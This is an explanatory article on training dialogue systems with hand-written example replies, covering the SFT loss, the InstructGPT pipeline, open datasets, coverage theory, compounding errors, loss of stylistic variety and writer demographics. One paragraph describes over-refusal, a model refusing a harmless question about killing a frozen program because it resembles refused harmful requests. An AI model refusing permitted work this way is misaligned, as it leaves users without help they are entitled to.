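# Hand-written example replies as training data for dialogue systems, and the problem of narrow coverage

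## How a dialogue system learns from hand-written replies

A dialogue system is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, that converses with people in ordinary language. Developers teach it how to answer partly by training it on example replies, which research papers often call demonstrations. Each one pairs a prompt with an answer that the system should imitate. For years people wrote these examples by hand. This takes time and money, so most collections hold between a thousand and a few tens of thousands of replies, written by whoever the developer could hire or persuade. Users ask for almost anything, in any tone, and some of their requests don't closely resemble any of the examples. This is the problem of narrow coverage.

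### From predicting text to answering a question

Before a language model learns from hand-written replies, it goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text, most of it from the internet. A model that has only been pretrained continues a text rather than answering it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Given "What is the capital of France?", the pretrained GPT-3 may add "(2 points)", as if the question were in an exam paper. A model's pretraining prior is the way it would continue a text based on pretraining alone.

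Supervised fine-tuning is further training that moves the model from such continuations towards replies. The developer takes a prompt, x, and a written reply, y, and joins them into one text, with a marker that closes each speaker's turn. For every token of the reply, the model computes a probability, given the prompt and the part of the reply that comes before. The loss, L, measures how improbable the written reply was under the model:

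L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the tokens of the reply, so the prompt supplies context but adds nothing to the loss. The training program then changes the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers L, and moves on to the next example. It usually goes through the whole set several times.

Suppose a writer answers the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, which uses natural logarithms.

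| Token of the reply | Probability before training | −log p | Probability after training | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| capital | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| France | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| full stop | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| end-of-turn marker | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
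| Loss for the reply | | 5.09 | | 0.86 |

Before training, the first word accounts for 3.00 of the total loss of 5.09, because the model also gives probability to many other continuations, including the exam paper. "Paris" accounts for only 0.11, because pretraining has already made the right city likely once the reply reaches "is". This example therefore mostly changes how the reply opens and where it stops. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a general claim of this kind, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use. A toy example cannot prove that. If the writer had stated an obscure fact in a single token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, that token would have added 4.61 to the loss, and training would also have strongly changed the content.

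The single word "Paris" would also have been a good answer. But raising the probability of "The" as the first token lowers the combined probability of all other openings, so the system learns the writer's habits of phrasing along with the facts. The loss also doesn't measure how bad a wrong answer is. According to CSET, supervised fine-tuning gives developers no standard way to train a model away from especially bad outputs, and a model trained on human examples copies the errors that people often make.

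A low loss is also an unreliable sign of good replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the fine-tuned model began to overfit after one pass through the examples, as measured by the loss on examples held back from training. The researchers trained for 16 passes anyway because human raters preferred the results. Zhou and colleagues likewise found no correlation between this kind of measure and the quality of the replies, and picked their final model by hand.

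### From scripts to contractors

Dialogue systems used hand-written replies before they used machine learning. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, released at MIT in 1966, matched patterns in the user's sentence and inserted parts of it into replies he had prepared. From 1995, Richard Wallace and a community of volunteers developed the Artificial Intelligence Markup Language (AIML), a language for storing pairs of patterns and replies. Their chatbot, A.L.I.C.E., won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike conversation programs, three times. Gaps in a scripted program are easy to find because the program can give only a stock phrase when no pattern matches. It improves only as fast as people can write new rules.

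The simplest dialogue system that learns from data finds the message most similar to the user's in a collection of conversations and returns the reply that followed it. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, used such a program as a baseline for models that compose a reply word by word. Earlier models trained on film subtitles and Twitter posts lacked a consistent personality because they averaged over many speakers. Zhang and colleagues therefore commissioned a dataset, Persona-Chat. They paired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gave each a short invented character to play, and collected 162,064 messages in 10,907 conversations.

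Curation, or deciding which examples to commission, keep, edit or throw out, determines the form of the replies before training starts. In one project, the team limited messages to 15 words. When early workers talked too much about themselves, the team added an instruction both to ask questions and to answer them. A model trained on these conversations learns from short, sociable turns because the rules allowed little else.

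*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to conversations that draw on factual knowledge. One worker played a curious learner, and the other, the "wizard", read passages from Wikipedia and used them in replies. The dataset contains 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, such as commuting and Gouda cheese. Each of the two datasets covers one kind of conversation, but a general assistant needs examples of every kind of task.

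### The InstructGPT pipeline

For this purpose, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and trained GPT-3 in three stages.

In the first stage, contractors wrote replies to prompts and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The training set had 12,725 prompts, of which contractors invented 11,295 and only 1,430 came from OpenAI's customers. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3 because it did not follow them well, so the team had to make up requests before it could build a system that would attract real ones. Some of these prompts were variations on a single instruction: a contractor wrote the instruction with several worked cases, and the team made several training examples from it by showing different cases each time. The replies were often very short, with a median of 18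 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. They ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. When people preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's.

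In the third stage, the model answered about 31,000 further prompts, all from customers. Training adjusted it towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on scores for its own answers, with the scoring learned from people's choices between answers. It can therefore use requests for which nobody has written a reply. The hand-written examples still have some influence, because most of the answers the contractors ranked came from models fine-tuned on those examples, and the penalty keeps the final model close to the first-stage model. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time, but that figure reflects all three stages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hand-written replies.

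Other groups soon wrote example sets that anyone could download. In April 2023 the software company Databricks released Dolly 2.0, a model trained on replies written by its own staff. The set holds 15,014 examples, according to TensorFlow's catalogue entry *databricks_dolly*. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company's chief executive put the number of writers at close to 5,000. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited volunteers over the internet. Later that year the AI platform Hugging Face published a set modelled on OpenAI's, which its *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes as the work of skilled annotators.

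| Set | Size | Writers of the replies | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, first stage | 12,725 training examples | About 40 contractors | 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Dolly 2.0 | 15,014 examples | Close to 5,000 Databricks employees | April 2023 | TensorFlow; Tech Brew |
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages, of which 69,614 are assistant replies | More than 13,500 volunteers took part; models wrote 8,576 of the messages | April 2023 | Kilcher and colleagues |
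| No Robots | 10,000 examples, 500 of them for testing | Skilled annotators | 2023 | Hugging Face |
| LIMA | 1,000 examples | The paper's authors (200), users of public websites (750), an existing collection of tasks (50) | 2023 | Zhou and colleagues |

Even then such sets were unusual. In *Free Dolly*, the software developer Willison found Dolly 2.0 interesting because, unlike other recent models of its kind, it was not trained on text derived from GPT-3. Kilcher and colleagues already described most open sets as machine-generated in 2023. By 2026, model-written replies appear to have replaced much of the hand-written data, but the proportion is uncertain because commercial developers seldom publish what their sets contain.

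### Coverage, representativeness, style and brittle behaviour

Coverage is the share of the requests a system will receive that resemble something in its training examples. For each of 50 test prompts, Zhou and colleagues looked for a training example with a somewhat related format, such as a letter or a piece of advice. They found one for 43 prompts, a coverage of 86%. The figure depends on what counts as resemblance, and counting by topic could give a quite different result.

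Representativeness is how closely the proportions in a dataset match those in real use. Of the 10,000 examples in No Robots, 4,560 are requests to generate a text, 1,240 are open questions and 1,120 are requests for brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues found the same shares (45.6%, 12.4% and 11.2%) in the prompts they analysed, which OpenAI's customers had sent before 2022. No Robots is therefore representative of those customers' requests, but not necessarily of requests from a hospital's patients or next year's schoolchildren.

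A reply's style is its length, tone, layout, opening and grammatical person, as distinct from its content. Zhou and colleagues collected answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and discarded any that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096 or written in the first person. The 400 answers they kept cover subjects from physics to cooking, but none is as short as one line.

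A brittle dialogue system performs well on requests like its examples but much worse when a request changes slightly or falls outside them. Dinan and colleagues measured a case of this by testing how often models picked, from a list of Wikipedia sentences, the one that the human wizard had used. A model trained only on the crowd workers' conversations chose correctly 22.5% of the time on topics from its training data and 12.2% of the time on 58 new topics. The new topics were no harder in themselves, since a simple word-matching program that learned nothing from the conversations did slightly better on them (7.6%) than on the familiar topics (5.8%). The drop therefore came from narrow coverage of topics and not from hand-writing, because crowd workers had produced the conversations for both sets of topics.

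Pretraining the same model on Reddit conversations nearly closed the gap, bringing the two scores to 24.5% and 23.7%. Today's assistants have had far more pretraining than that, so an unfamiliar topic alone is less likely to make them fail. Tests for brittle behaviour therefore also have to cover unfamiliar formats, tones and kinds of request.

### Three faults that need different remedies

A set may have too few examples. Zhou and colleagues included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, with replies that refused in part or in full. Thirteen prompts, however well chosen, can cover only a small fraction of the ways people word harmful requests, so more examples of the same kind would help.

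A larger training set need not make up for examples of the wrong kind, as Ouyang and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public research tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than one fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 contractor-written replies. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of tasks. Research datasets favour classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison is not clean, because the sets also differed in the style of their answers and the judges came from the same pool of contractors who had written the smaller set.

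Replies that all sound alike are a separate fault, which can occur even in a large set with well-proportioned prompts. Some developers want the uniformity. Zhou and colleagues deliberately paired varied prompts with replies in one even tone, many of which began by acknowledging the question, after early experiments suggested that a consistent format improved the model. The drawback is that users who want a blunt line or a joke get the same even tone. Having the same writers answer twice as many prompts under the same guidelines does not make the replies more varied in style.

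## What theory predicts when the examples leave gaps

The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on the examples, so two models can have the same loss and still answer a request missing from the examples in completely different ways. Which model a developer gets depends on how much training on one prompt changes the replies to other prompts.

If a model had separate parameters for every possible prompt, training would change its answers to the prompts in the set and leave its answers to all other prompts as they were after pretraining. Real language models use the same parameters for all prompts, so each example also changes the answers to prompts outside the set. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study a simplified model in which this carry-over is easy to calculate. In this model, each prompt and its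 possible continuations have fixed lists of numbers, called features, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. In a real model the features come mostly from pretraining.

Suppose such a model can either answer a question or continue it like an exam paper, and that at first it has a 12% probability of answering any prompt. Training on one example, about the capital of France, raises this to 88% for that prompt. The log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of answering divided by the probability of continuing) rise by 4, from −2 to 2. For other prompts, the log-odds rise in proportion to the overlap between their features and those of the example. The overlaps below are invented.

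| Prompt | Overlap with the example | Rise in log-odds | Probability of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France (the example) | 1 | 4 | 88% |
| Capital of Peru | 0.9 | 3.6 | 83% |
| Advice about a quarrel | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| A half-finished limerick | 0.1 | 0.4 | 17% |

The writer chooses the first row, and pretraining largely determines the rest. Where the overlap is small, the model stays close to its pretraining prior, and Anthropic has reported this kind of reversion in its own models. A large overlap can also do harm. If a few examples show refusals of requests about killing people, the model may also refuse a question about killing a frozen computer program, because the question shares enough features with those examples. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. In a real network, the features also shift during training, so nobody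 can determine the overlaps in advance.

### The share of requests with no example

The size of a set and the way people choose its prompts both affect how many requests have no example. Suppose that users' requests fall into 1,000 kinds, and that the frequency of each kind is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The commonest kind then makes up 13.4% of traffic, the second half as much, and the thousandth about 0.013%. Suppose also that the prompts in the set are a random sample of this traffic. A kind with frequency p is missing from one example with probability 1 − p, and from all n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected share of traffic in kinds with no example is therefore

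M(n) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

where the sum runs over all the kinds. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove how large this share can get whatever the frequencies are. The fourth column of the table gives their limit for 1,000 kinds. The last column changes one assumption: the writers never produce certain kinds of request, which together make up 15% of traffic and include common and rare kinds alike.

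| Examples | Kinds with no example | Share of traffic in those kinds | Upper limit for any frequencies | Share if writers never produce 15% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 892 | 41% | 82% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 666 | 21% | 37% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 248 | 5.3% | 7.4% | 19% |
| 13,000 | 53 | 0.95% | 2.8% | 15.5% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.4% | 15% |

LIMA had 1,000 examples and the first stage of InstructGPT had about 13,000. On these assumptions, the larger set would cut the gap from about a fifth of traffic to a hundredth. It would help much less with a blind spot, because the same writers keep producing the same kinds of request. In the last column, going from 13,000 to 100,000 examples narrows the gap by half a percentage point.

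A blind spot is also harder to notice than a shortage of examples. Berend and Kontorovich describe an estimate of the missing share, dating back to Alan Turing's codebreaking, that divides the number of examples that are the only one of their kind by the size of the set. With 1,000 examples drawn from real traffic, about 209 would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be 21%, which is correct. With the blind spot, about 190 would be, so the estimate would be 19%, although the true share is 31%. A developer can detect requests that the writers never thought of only by comparing the examples with real traffic.

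Some kinds of request may have only one example. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a theoretical paper on data with many rare subgroups, points out that a sample will contain some of them exactly once and others not at all. In the example above, with 1,000 examples, a further 12% of traffic belongs to kinds that appear once. For those requests, the system has only one writer's reply to learn from, including any mistake or odd habit in it.

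Real demand is also uneven, but it need not follow the 1/rank rule. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real conversations with language models, sorts them into 36 topics. The largest, business and finance, accounts for 9.3%, and the smallest, fan fiction and other fiction, accounts for 0.1%. Under the 1/rank rule, those shares would be 24% and 0.7%. Several topics are about equally popular, and the rare ones are rarer than the rule implies. A different curve would change the percentages in the table but not the 15% floor.

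We can limit the missing share only if the number of kinds is also limited. Berend and Kontorovich show that with infinitely many kinds, the share can fall arbitrarily slowly as the set grows, so no set is large enough to guarantee any particular coverage.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a conversation, the system's earlier replies become part of the next prompt. During training a writer supplies those earlier replies, but in use the system does. Suppose a user asks for vegetarian recipes and the system's second suggestion contains chicken. A competent writer would hardly ever make that suggestion, so the examples don't show what to do after it. The system may apologise, or it may continue as if the chicken recipe were acceptable.

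*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert's actions, such as steering in a racing game. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Suppose that, in situations the expert gets into, the program departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of ε per step, and that each step carries a penalty of at most 1. Over T steps, the program's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

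If a step is one turn of a conversation and ε is 2%, the limit for 10 turns is 10² × 0.02 = 2 extra bad turns. If the error rate stayed at 2% on every turn, the expected number would be 0.2. The limit grows with the square of the number of turns because the 2% is an average over the turns. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first turn, which then has a 20% chance of going wrong. A bad first turn also makes the other nine bad, so the expected number of bad turns is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

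Most cases should be milder than that. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the one before. For the same error rate and length, his formula gives about 0.98 bad turns. The limit is also uninformative for long conversations. At 50 turns it is 50, which allows every turn to be bad.

People can rescue a conversation, for instance by repeating that they don't eat meat. Ross and colleagues prove a smaller limit, uTε, for cases in which one mistake never adds more than u to the total penalty, but here ε must be the error rate in situations that the program itself gets into. Their method for lowering that rate is called DAgger. The program acts, an expert records the right action for each situation it reached, and the developer adds these records to the training set and retrains the program. The equivalent for dialogue would be to have writers continue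 conversations in which the system has already made a mistake. A training set in which people wrote both sides of every conversation covers few such repairs, however skilled the writers were.

Fourteen years later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the growth with length can disappear. In the form that Rohatgi and colleagues give for text, their result has two conditions. Training must minimise the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, and some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the writers' distribution of replies exactly. Score each whole conversation between 0 and 1. The model's average score then falls short of the writers' by at most D, where, with probability at least 1 − δ,

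D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of example conversations and |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. Conversation length doesn't appear in the formula. If the numerator were 100, then 10,000 examples would keep the shortfall to 0.1 and 40,000 would keep it to 0.05, whether the conversations had two turns or fifty. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who assume only an average error per step about the program. D measures how far the model's distribution over entire conversations is from the writers', so it already includes the effects of an early mistake.

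The second condition seldom holds exactly. For example, writers may rely on a web page that the model never sees. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no setting of the parameters fits exactly, the error can again grow with sequence length, even though a good model is available. If the best available model has a squared distance of 0.01 from the writers, training on the next token may produce one whose squared distance is around 0.1 for sequences of 10 tokens and close to its maximum for sequences of 100. They also prove that any objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem in the worst case. A known method avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical.

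Foster, Block and Misra's theorem also assumes that the opening prompts in use come from the same source as those in training. It removes the penalty for length but does not cover kinds of request missing from the training examples. If every example is a single exchange, even an ordinary follow-up question is one of these, and Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA often failed in conversations of several turns.

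### Why a few replies narrow the style

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) measures how much more alike a model's answers become after fine-tuning. It attributes the loss of variety to the neglect of rare patterns in the examples and the forgetting of what the model learned in pretraining.

Forgetting follows from the loss. Suppose a pretrained model gives four good openings for a letter of thanks a probability of 25% each, and the only example of such a letter uses the first. The loss on that opening is 1.39, and it falls toward 0 as the opening's probability approaches 100%. The other three openings were just as good, but their probabilities fall toward zero because the loss compares the model only with the reply that somebody wrote. A second example with a different opening would preserve some of the variety.

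It is less obvious why a model would neglect a rare pattern. Suppose that 95 of 100 replies to requests for advice open with a sympathetic remark and 5 with a joke, and that nothing in the requests shows which will get the joke. The loss is lowest when the model jokes 5% of the time, so a perfectly trained model would keep the rare pattern. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute neglect to fine-tuning on small, curated sets, which they say tends to overfit the dominant pattern. On this account, neglect comes from how the model is trained, and it could vary with the number of passes through the set or the size of each adjustment.

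Klypa and Cherednichenko tested their account by changing the loss. To counter neglect, they used focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives that token. With γ = 2, a token at 90% keeps 1% of its loss and a token at 20% keeps 64%, so training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned. To counter forgetting, they used a method called GEM, which they prove is equivalent to computing the ordinary loss on an exaggerated version of the model's probabilities, in which likely tokens are even likelier. The push to raise a token's probability therefore weakens sooner, which leaves more probability for the alternatives.

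They then measured how many words and phrases several answers to the same short prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher means less variety. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the overlap from 12.7 to 44.5. The overlap was 29.3 with focal loss, 27.7 with GEM, and 21.2 with the two combined. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the quality of the answers between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5 for all four fine-tuned versions.

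These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because both alternative losses also make a model less certain in general, which would increase variety whatever had reduced it. The replies also came from Alpaca, a set written by a language model, so the experiment tests how models fit a limited set of examples, not whether it matters if a person or a machine wrote them.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) changed the examples and kept the loss the same. They had a model write five solutions to each of a set of programming problems, each time showing it the earlier solutions and asking for a different one. Then they trained the model on all five as if it had written them independently. On HumanEval+, a standard set of such problems, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct rose from 85.1% to 96.0%, while the success rate of a single attempt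 fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.5%. A control model, trained on five solutions per problem that it had written without seeing the others, gained only 0.7 points on the 100-attempt measure, so the extra solutions helped because they differed.

Code is very different from conversation, and a model wrote these examples, but the comparison points to a weakness of hand-written sets. They usually contain one reply per prompt because each further reply takes as much work as the first. Fithian and colleagues also cite Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that training on a single approach to each problem reduced the chance of finding a solution over many attempts, even when the set as a whole was balanced between approaches. If the same holds for style, a set with equal numbers of formal and playful replies could still teach the system only one manner for each kind of request.

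### How many kinds of request there are

Every figure for the missing share in this section depends on the assumption that there are 1,000 kinds of request, but nobody has a list of them. What counts as one kind also depends on the model. If an example about France improves a model's answers about Peru as much as an example about Peru would, questions about the two countries belong to the same kind for that model. More pretraining can merge kinds, as pretraining on Reddit conversations largely did for the familiar and new topics in the test by Dinan and colleagues.

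The same formula, with frequencies again proportional to 1/rank, shows how much depends on this.

| Kinds the model distinguishes | Missing share with 200 examples | With 1,000 | With 13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 21% | 0.95% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 41% | 16% |

A thousand examples may thus leave 1% of traffic uncovered or 41%, and the theory gives no way to determine which. For some uncovered requests, the pretraining prior alone may be enough to produce a good answer. The row that applies may also differ between aspects of a reply, since the same model may need few examples for a new topic but many for a new tone.

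## Who wrote the datasets, in what styles, and how they compare with real requests

How well a dataset covers real requests depends on what its writers produced and what users ask. Researchers therefore check who wrote the examples, look for repeated wording and topics, and compare the prompts with records of real use. These audits can reveal a gap in the data, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether the gap changes a system's answers.

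### A few people write most of the examples

InstructGPT's first training set averaged about 320 examples per contractor, and Dolly 2.0's averaged about three per Databricks employee. These averages don't show how unevenly people contribute. OpenAssistant had more than 13,500 volunteers, but Kilcher and colleagues report that a few very active ones supplied a significant proportion of the data, and they expect the data to over-represent those people's values and interests.

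The most detailed measurements of how a dataset's writers affect a model trained on it come from older datasets that test language understanding. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three for which they knew who had written each item. For MNLI, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Crowd workers also wrote multiple-choice questions based on a scientific fact for OpenBookQA and questions about everyday knowledge for CommonsenseQA.

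| Dataset | Items | Writers | Share by the five most productive | Accuracy without writer's identity | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

Two questions drawn at random from CommonsenseQA have at least a 10% chance of coming from the same person. If all 132 writers had contributed equally, the chance would be 0.8%.

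The last two columns come from an experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018. Geva and colleagues fine-tuned it on each dataset twice, once unchanged and once with a code identifying the writer before every item. Knowing the writer would help if, for instance, one person tended to make the right option the longest. Accuracy rose in all three datasets, although the rise for CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

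A second experiment tested whether a model could recognise writers from their prose, which would make the code unnecessary. BERT had to attribute each item to one of the five most productive writers or to "other". The researchers measured F1, which combines the share of a person's items that the model finds with the share of its attributions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the five main writers of CommonsenseQA. It was 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA writer, who produced 24% of that set, and below 0.5 for all five MNLI writers.

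The third experiment tested BERT on examples written by people missing from its training data. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues held out five groups of five people who had written few examples, trained the model on everyone else's, and compared its accuracy on each group's examples with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points, though each group had only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are uncertain. In CommonsenseQA it was lower for two groups and higher for three, and in MNLI it was lower for three groups, by at most 5 points.

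To test whether some writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out the items of each of the five most productive writers in turn. They then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's items into the training data, removing other items to keep its size constant. This should have made little difference if the questions were hard in themselves, but in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points. In MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. The researchers suggest this may be because MNLI is larger and its items are spread more evenly among writers, but the comparison can't separate those two causes. It also isn't evidence against hand-writing itself, since people wrote the items in all three datasets.

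### Shortcuts and copied patterns

Many writers can still produce similar items if they take the same shortcuts. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked crowd workers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225 questions from 73 people. They logged keystrokes and working time, and measured six possible signs of a shortcut, including copying the passage's wording, putting the right answer first, and asking about the first or last sentence.

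Many of the questions could be answered without reading them. A model given the passage and the four options, but not the question, chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models given only partial information like this did better on questions written by the people who relied most on shortcuts.

Malaviya and colleagues then trained a model on questions from the third of writers who scored highest on a combined measure of shortcuts, and tested it on the remaining questions. It answered 83.4% correctly, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers. Having fewer writers did not by itself lower accuracy in this dataset. Averaged over the study's seven comparisons, models trained on questions from randomly chosen writers were as accurate as models trained on a random mix of everybody's questions. One reason may be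 that the team asked each worker to write no more than 32 questions, so nobody could dominate the set as the top contributors to CommonsenseQA did. The team found no significant link between shortcuts and either passage length or the number of questions a person had already written, so shorter assignments might not help.

The people who commission a dataset can also cause repetition. Their instructions to crowd workers usually include sample items. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied 14 datasets whose instructions contained an average of 8.4 samples. The most common word pattern in each dataset's samples appeared, on average, in 72.7% of those samples and 60.5% of the items that workers then wrote. For one part of MC-TACO, a set of questions about time, all three samples used "How long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions. Workers could also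 have written "For how much time" or "What is the duration".

To check whether the pattern was just the natural way to ask, Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without samples for two of the datasets. The dominant pattern was much rarer without samples, which is good evidence that the samples caused most of the repetition.

They also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model T5 and compared their scores, out of 100, on test items with and without the pattern. The table shows how much lower the scores were without the pattern, averaged over the six datasets on which they tested both sizes.

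| Training items | Model with 220 million parameters | Model with 770 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Only items with the pattern | 8.6 points | 4.4 points |
| All items | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |

Both the fuller training data and the larger model reduced the gap. The full sets also contained more items, so some of the improvement from the fuller data may come from quantity rather than variety. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the trend suggests that today's systems would be less sensitive to such a repeated phrase.

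### From test questions to example replies

None of these is a chatbot dataset, and the accuracy figures don't carry over to one. On a multiple-choice question, a model can use the writer's habits to guess the right answer. A model trained on example replies has no options to choose from and learns the habits directly. A small pool of writers should therefore affect an assistant's style at least as much as it affected these models, but we can't tell from these studies how much it would harm the assistant's answers.

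Some evidence from InstructGPT suggests that differences between people can be modest. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors who ranked answers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. But ranking answers reveals less of a person's style than writing one, and OpenAI had selected its contractors partly for agreement with its researchers.

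Written guidelines for an assistant dataset can have a similar effect to sample items. OpenAssistant asked its volunteers to be friendly and polite even to rude users, to keep replies concise and to maintain a consistent tone. If a user wanted an opinion, the reply had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. On medical, legal or chemical questions, it had to warn that a language model can be wrong. Kilcher and colleagues observed that models trained on the data followed these guidelines very consistently, so replies from thousands of writers can still teach a system a single manner, as the project intended.

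The same guidelines narrowed the prompts by ruling out typos, grammatical errors, prompts without a clear request, and requests that the assistant could only refuse, all of which occur in real messages. The project did ask volunteers to vary their phrasing, politeness and context, and to write questions that reflect real needs.

Guidelines also can't guarantee that volunteers write the replies themselves. ChatGPT was already popular when OpenAssistant collected its data, and some volunteers pasted in its answers. The organisers banned people they caught and deleted messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some of ChatGPT's text probably remains. The style of messages counted as human may therefore come partly from a machine.

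### The writers' backgrounds and languages

Developers have published only rough descriptions of their writers. At OpenAI, 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey, so each respondent accounts for about 5% of the sample. OpenAssistant's organisers received 270 answers through the project's chat server, a method that favours active contributors. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a third group, who supplied judgements for training a dialogue system.

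| | InstructGPT contractors | OpenAssistant volunteers | Annotators in the 2022 dialogue project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% male, 44% female | 89% male | 45% male, 54% female |
| Age | 74% under 35 | Median of 26 | 48% under 35 |
| Nationality or residence | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | No figures | All living in the United Kingdom |
| Language | About 96% of the data in English | 35 languages, mainly English and Spanish | English as everyone's first language |

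Each group of writers is narrow in a different way, largely because of how the developer recruited them. OpenAI hired freelancers online, and nearly nine in ten of those who answered its survey had a university degree. OpenAssistant grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine learning community. In the British group, 81% were white and only 3% were 65 or older. These differences don't show that one demographic group writes worse replies than another, but they make some omissions more likely. A 26-year-old writer, for example, will probably think of fewer questions about pensions or hearing aids.

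OpenAI's selection procedure may have made its group more uniform. The company tested candidates and favoured those who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and who wrote good replies to delicate prompts. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because they wanted to communicate closely with people working full-time. They state that the group doesn't represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

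OpenAI estimates that the true share of English in its data may be 99% or more, because the program that identified languages made mistakes. Published figures for OpenAssistant conflict. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists English at 50%, German at 20% and Spanish at 10%. Kilcher and colleagues report that English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian together account for over 83% of the messages, so the German figure can't be a share of messages. They rank Spanish among the two dominant languages and attribute its prominence to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning.

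### Measures of variety

Developers who want varied examples need a way to measure variety, but each common measure can miss differences that matter to users.

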